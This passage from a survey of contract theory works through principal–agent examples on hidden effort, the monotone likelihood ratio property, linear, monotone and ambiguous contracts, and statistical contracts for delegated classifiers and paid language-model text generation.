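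One of their examples, with two effort levels, shows how the loss arises. A project is worth 102 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Low effort costs the agent 9.1 and succeeds one time in ten, while high effort costs 100 and always succeeds. Welfare is therefore 1.1 under low effort and 2 under high effort. To induce high effort, the principal must pay a bonus of 90.9/0.9 = 101 for success, which leaves it a profit of 1. It can induce low effort with a bonus of 91, which costs it 9.1 on average and leaves an expected profit of 1.1. The principal therefore chooses low effort, and welfare is 1.1 instead of 2. In the same family of examples, if low effort succeeds only one time in a hundred, the highest possible welfare is 1.98 times the welfare under the principal's choice.

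The proof that the principal can earn at least 1/E of the highest welfare leaves out any effort that is never worth inducing and lists the remaining E from easiest to hardest. Each effort on the list adds to welfare, and these increases sum to the highest welfare. To induce a given effort, the principal pays only for the highest output, and the agent's best alternative is the next easier effort. The agent's rent equals what it could get by choosing that easier effort. Under the MLRP, the easier effort reduces the chance of the highest output by at least as large a proportion as it reduces average output, so the rent is no more than the welfare from the easier effort. The principal's profit from inducing an effort is therefore at least the welfare that effort adds. The largest of the E increases is at least 1/E of the highest welfare, and the principal can always choose the effort that produces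 it.

Balmaceda and colleagues interpret the number of effort levels as a measure of the agent's discretion, so hidden effort can cause larger losses in jobs with more discretion. The bound is the same if one compares the principal's profit with what it could earn without the floor on pay. With two effort levels, the bound of 2 holds even without the MLRP.

The worst cases have tiny profits compared with the sums at stake, and the bound tightens when even the worst output is worth something. Suppose every output is worth at least v more than the minimum wage, and welfare differs by at most M between efforts. The worst ratio is then

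[ME + (E − 1)v]/[M + (E − 1)v].

With five effort levels, M = 10 and v = 5, this is 2.3 instead of 5. But if the minimum wage is higher than the lowest output, the loss is unbounded, because the principal may decide not to hire anyone.

### When rising pay earns a fraction of the optimum

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) compares the best unrestricted contract with the best linear contract and the best monotone contract, under which pay never falls as output rises. With n possible actions, the best linear contract always earns the principal at least 1/n of the highest possible welfare. Monotone contracts cannot guarantee much more, because in some cases with the MLRP the best one earns only about 1/(n − 1) of what the best unrestricted contract earns.

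A small version of their construction has three effort levels and four outputs.

| | Output 0 | Output 1,000 | Output 1,001 | Output 1,002 | Cost of effort | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium effort | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 980 | 20.01 |
| High effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |

The MLRP holds for every pair of efforts. The best contract pays 98,000 for an output of exactly 1,001 and nothing for any other output. The agent earns 980 on average from medium effort, which just covers its cost, and nothing from low or high effort. The principal keeps all of the welfare, 20.01.

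A rising contract must pay at least as much for an output of 1,002 as for 1,001. High effort always produces 1,002 and costs the agent only 20 more than medium effort, so pay for 1,001 can exceed pay for 1,000 by only about 20. The principal therefore has to attach nearly all the pay to an output of 1,000, which low effort produces 1% of the time.

| Contract | Effort | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
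| 98,000 for exactly 1,001 | Medium | 20.01 |
| Best rising contract: 989.7 for 1,000 and 1,009.9 for more | Medium | 10.11 |
| Best linear contract: 98.99% of output | Medium | 10.11 |
| No pay | Low | 10.00 |

The MLRP does not prevent this because it compares two efforts at a time. An output of 1,001 rules out low effort, and 1,002 is even better evidence of hard work. But the principal wants medium effort, and 1,002 proves that the agent did something else. The same conflict produced falling pay in the four-output example in the section on Grossman and Hart. Here it costs the principal half its profit.

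The contract that pays 98,000 is hardly practical, because an agent who produced 1,002 could throw away one unit and collect the 98,000. A realistic comparison would probably exclude that contract, which makes the rising contract look less bad.

Dütting and colleagues also show that if welfare rises with effort and the MLRP holds, the problem disappears and some best contract pays only for the highest output. Starting from any best contract, the principal can move pay from a lower output to the highest while keeping average pay at the intended effort the same. This makes easier efforts less attractive to the agent and harder ones more attractive. If a harder effort becomes as good for the agent as the intended one, the principal can have the agent switch to it and keep the extra welfare. In the example, the principal would lose from the switch because high effort has less welfare than medium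 effort.

Large losses also require efforts that differ widely in average output. If the average outputs of all the efforts lie within a factor of four of each other, a linear contract earns at least a quarter of the optimum, however many efforts there are. The guarantee worsens with the logarithm of the range of average outputs, and a similar bound holds for the range of costs. Limiting the number of possible outputs does not bound the loss, which can be arbitrarily large with as few as three.

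Dütting and colleagues also argue for linear pay when the principal knows each action's cost and average output but not its output distribution. For a given average output, a linear contract pays the same on average whatever the distribution, and they prove that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. Carroll's principal, by contrast, knows some actions completely and others not at all.

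### Leaving the pay rule open

In the three-effort example, the principal can recover the lost profit without ever paying less for higher output if it does not tell the agent exactly how it will pay. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) lets the principal announce several pay rules without saying which one will apply. The agent is averse to this kind of uncertainty, so it judges each action by the rule under which that action does worst, and chooses the action whose worst case is best. All the rules must cost the principal the same at the intended effort, or the agent could guess which one the principal would use.

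Suppose the principal wants medium effort and announces two rules. One pays 980 for any output of 1,000 or more, and the other pays 98,000 for any output of 1,001 or more.

| Effort | Agent's gain if 1,000 is enough | Agent's gain if 1,001 is needed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | −20 | 97,000 | −20 |

The agent is willing to choose medium effort, and the principal keeps 20.01. The demanding rule deters low effort and the lenient rule deters high effort.

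The paper proves that this always works under the MLRP. If pay must never fall as output rises, two single-step rules are enough, one with its step at the lowest output that the intended effort can produce and the other with its step at the highest. If pay can take any shape, two rules that each pay for a single output are enough. Without the MLRP, the principal may need as many rules as there are rival actions or outputs, whichever is fewer.

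If no output has a negative value, ambiguity can multiply the principal's profit by up to n − 1, where n is the number of actions. The gain can also be small, as in one of the paper's examples with the MLRP, where profit rises from 21.4 to 21.5. With two actions there is no gain, because there is only one other action to deter.

Dütting, Feldman and colleagues think that many contracts are vague on purpose. An assistant professor may know that a reasonable research record brings promotion and an excellent one brings a bigger promotion, without knowing exactly what counts as either. However, the theory depends heavily on how the agent deals with uncertainty. If the agent can choose its action at random, the principal gains nothing from ambiguity. In the example, an agent that exerts high effort one time in 10,000 and low effort otherwise gets at least 9.7 on average under either rule, so it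 would no longer choose medium effort.

An agent can also protect itself by insisting on a type of contract that prevents this trick. The paper shows that a class of pay rules is safe exactly when, for any two rules in it, one always pays at least as much as the other. Linear contracts without a base salary are safe because a higher share of output never pays less.

### The budget and the two error rates

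As the section on limited liability showed, a threshold scheme works like a statistical test, which pays a shirker with probability α and a worker with probability β. The agent works if B(β − α) is at least c, where B is the bonus and c the extra cost of high effort. The test's two error rates are α and 1 − β, so the smallest bonus it allows is

B = c/(1 − sum of the two error rates),

and average pay is Bβ, or

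c/(1 − α/β).

A principal with a tight budget wants the test with the smallest sum of errors, while one that cares about average pay wants the test with the smallest ratio of α to β. In the rising example with an effort cost of 20, these tests are two of the contracts from the section on limited liability.

| Outputs that earn the bonus | Shirker paid | Worker not paid | Sum of errors | Bonus | Average pay |
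|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling or high | 50% | 20% | 70% | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| High only | 20% | 55% | 75% | 80 | 36 |

*Delegated Classification* applies the budget version to machine learning. A client pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients who should or shouldn't be admitted to hospital. The provider secretly chooses how many training examples to use, and more examples cost more. The client then tests the classifier on its own cases and pays according to the number of correct answers. It wants the most accurate classifier it can get without any payment exceeding its budget.

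With two possible training sets, the smallest budget is the difference in cost divided by the total variation distance between the two distributions of the count. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or one minus the smallest possible sum of a test's two error probabilities. The smallest budget equals the cost difference if the distributions do not overlap, and no budget is enough if they are identical. Under the MLRP, the contract with the smallest budget pays a bonus when the count is above a cutoff, because the Karlin–Rubin theorem gives a cutoff test.

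With more than two training sets, the MLRP is not enough. Suppose that the efforts in the rising example also include a medium one, which costs 12 and produces low, middling and high output with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The MLRP still holds. To induce high effort, pay of x for middling and y for high output must satisfy

0.05x + 0.25y ≥ 20 and −0.05x + 0.15y ≥ 8.

The first condition deters low effort and the second deters medium effort. Adding them gives 0.4y ≥ 28, so the smallest budget that works is 70, with pay of 50 for middling output. A contract with a single bonus needs a budget of 80, whichever cutoff it uses. Paying for middling output helps deter low effort but makes medium effort more attractive, so the best payment for it is between zero and the full budget.

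The paper's condition for a cutoff requires diminishing returns as well as the MLRP. It concerns the lowest result that is more likely under the most expensive training set than under the second most expensive. The chance of reaching at least that result must be concave in the training set's cost. In the example, the chance of high output rises by 0.10 for the first 12 units of cost and by 0.15 for the next 8, so the condition fails. When the condition holds, the provider is tempted only by the second most expensive option, and the client can calculate the contract as if only the two most expensive options existed. Without such structure, finding the cheapest contract that pays either a fixed bonus or nothing is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

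The paper tests these ideas on a public database of learning curves, which record how accurate standard methods become as they train on more examples, from 16 to about 33,000. The contract with the smallest budget was a threshold scheme in more than 85% of cases. Restricting the client to simple contracts generally raised the budget by less than 1%.

The budget depended both on the cost of training and on how easily the client could tell a well-trained classifier from one trained on slightly fewer examples. For example, two methods of recognising handwritten digits both reached about 94% accuracy with roughly 23,000 examples, but the client needed a far larger budget for one than for the other.

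Because a client that knew the whole learning curve would hardly need a provider, the paper also has the client estimate the curve from a small pilot dataset and extrapolate. When the client had up to 1,000 pilot examples, the provider trained on roughly 10 to 30 times as many. A client that underestimated how accurate the classifier would become lost a little accuracy, but one that overestimated it even slightly set the cutoff too high, and the provider's best response was to use the smallest training set.

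### Paying for generated text

In *Delegated Classification*, both sides know what each training set costs, but a company that buys text from a language model usually does not know the seller's costs. Sellers charge a fixed price per token, the small pieces of text that models produce, so they can increase their profit by secretly using a cheaper model. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) proposed that the buyer score each response automatically and pay according to the score.

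The buyer wants the seller to use its most expensive model. The buyer knows how each model's scores are distributed, but about costs it knows only that this model costs at most b more than the cheapest. The contract must work for any costs within that limit. In the worst case, every cheaper model saves the seller the full b, so using any of them must reduce the seller's expected pay by at least b.

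The error-rate formulas then hold for any number of models, with b in place of c. The buyer judges each test by the cheaper model on which it performs worst. If R is the smallest worst-case sum of errors that any test achieves, the smallest budget is b/(1 − R). If ρ is the smallest worst-case ratio of α to β, the lowest average pay is b/(1 − ρ).

The MLRP alone is enough to make the contract with the smallest budget a bonus for a score above a cutoff. Diminishing returns were needed before because a cheap alternative saves more than an expensive one but is easier to detect. Here the buyer assumes that all alternatives save the same amount, so the most tempting one is always the hardest to detect, which under the MLRP is the second most expensive model. This assumption raises the required budget. In the example with low, medium and high effort, a principal that knew only that high effort costs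 at most 20 more than low effort would need a budget of 133 instead of 70. Saig and colleagues prove that the budget rises by a factor of at most the upper bound on the cost difference divided by the smallest cost difference, which here is 20/8, or 2.5.

The experiments used open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with the cost of each estimated from its electricity use. On two sets of programming problems, where a response either passes or fails, not knowing the costs raised the payment by 14.9% and 14.7%. The contract was more expensive for the easier set because the smaller models did better on it, which made passing weaker evidence that the seller had used the largest.

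The third experiment used 80 conversational prompts, and another language model scored the responses from 1 to 10. The table gives the results, in dollars per million tokens, for contracts in which pay never falls as the score rises.

| Aim | What the buyer minimises | Costs known | Costs unknown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average pay | Average pay | 4.19 | 4.82 | 15% |
| Lowest budget | Highest payment | 6.16 | 6.63 | 8% |

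Saig and colleagues give 1.7% for the second increase, but this does not match their own figures. The contract with the lowest budget paid nothing for the lowest score, a base amount for the middle scores and more for the highest. The MLRP would have led to a single cutoff, so the scores must not have had it. The electricity costs are rough estimates, and the prompts are a small sample of what customers ask for.

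### Paying for advice and for control

*Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025) studies how a venture capital firm should pay a junior analyst who investigates a company and recommends that the firm invest or pass. The analyst's effort can improve the recommendation but does not affect the company's return. The company is either good or bad, and the analyst chooses how accurately to find out which, at an increasing marginal cost. The firm can observe the company's return later even if it passed on the deal, so it can reward the analyst for a good recommendation to pass.

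The contract must motivate the analyst to investigate and to report honestly. A bonus only for successful investments would make the analyst recommend every deal. Keppo and Li prove that the firm never needs more than two different bonuses, with no pay in all other cases. One bonus is enough if good and bad companies are equally likely, their return distributions are mirror images, and the MLRP holds. The analyst earns it by recommending a company whose return ends up above a high cutoff or rejecting one whose return ends up below a low cutoff. The MLRP here relates the return to the company's quality, not to the analyst's effort.

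In their numerical example, a dollar invested in the company returns 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 if the company is good and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 if it is bad. Not investing returns 1 for certain. The best bonus is 1/6, paid when the analyst recommends a company that returns 2 or rejects one that returns 0. The analyst then investigates until certain, and the firm's average return after paying the analyst is 1.1. If the analyst instead receives a share of the firm's return, the best share is 1/12, the analyst is only 75% accurate, and the firm's average is 1.008. The firm would get 1 without an analyst, so it gains less than a tenth as much from the share as from the bonus.

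Without the MLRP, the best contract can pay the bonus for intermediate returns instead of extreme ones. In another example, returns of 0 and 2 are each as likely for a good company as for a bad one, while a return of 1.5 is three times as likely for a good company and a return of 0.5 is three times as likely for a bad one. The firm should reward a recommendation followed by a return of 1.5 or a rejection followed by a return of 0.5, and pay nothing when the return is 0 or 2.

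A power company or a health insurer may have far more evidence than a single return. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* considers a system whose state, such as the frequency of an electricity grid, changes over time in response to control and random noise. The agent secretly chooses between an easy and a demanding way of controlling the system. The principal chooses how long to observe a noisy record of it, then makes one of two payments. Under the best rule, the principal pays the higher amount when the likelihood ratio of the whole record is above a cutoff.

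The cutoff applies to the likelihood ratio, not to any simple measure of performance. The demanding method changes both the system's average and how much it fluctuates, so the logarithm of the ratio depends on the squares and products of the observations. An unusually steady record may therefore be better evidence of effort than one with a high average. A record of hundreds of measurements has no natural order from low to high, so the MLRP does not apply to it directly. But the likelihood ratio is a single number that always has the property, so the principal can base pay on it.

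The payments again depend on the two error rates. Let c be the extra cost of the demanding method in units of utility, adjusted for the delay before payment. Without a floor on pay, the agent's utility from the two payments is

c(1 − α)/(β − α) and −cα/(β − α),

so the lower payment is a fine. With a floor of zero, the lower payment is zero and the higher one is worth c/(β − α) to the agent.

In one of the paper's two applications, an insurer wants a client who weighs 65 kg to walk about 7,150 steps a day instead of 4,550, but observes only the client's weight, once a week. The client's utility is the square root of the payment. The insurer does best to wait 80 weeks and then pay either $217 or nothing. The published figures imply that an active client earns the payment about 66% of the time and an inactive one about 15%. The expected cost is $122, whereas an insurer that could count the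 steps would need to pay only about $25. In the other application, an electricity grid operator needs only 1.8 seconds of data to decide whether a generator has earned a payment of about $32.

A longer record makes the test more accurate, which lowers the payment. But the paper assumes that the client is less patient than the insurer, so a later payment has to be larger. By week 80, the delay alone has raised the expected cost by 90%.

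The paper assumes that the contract has only two payments so that agents can understand it. A principal free to choose any payments would follow Holmström's formula for a risk-averse agent.
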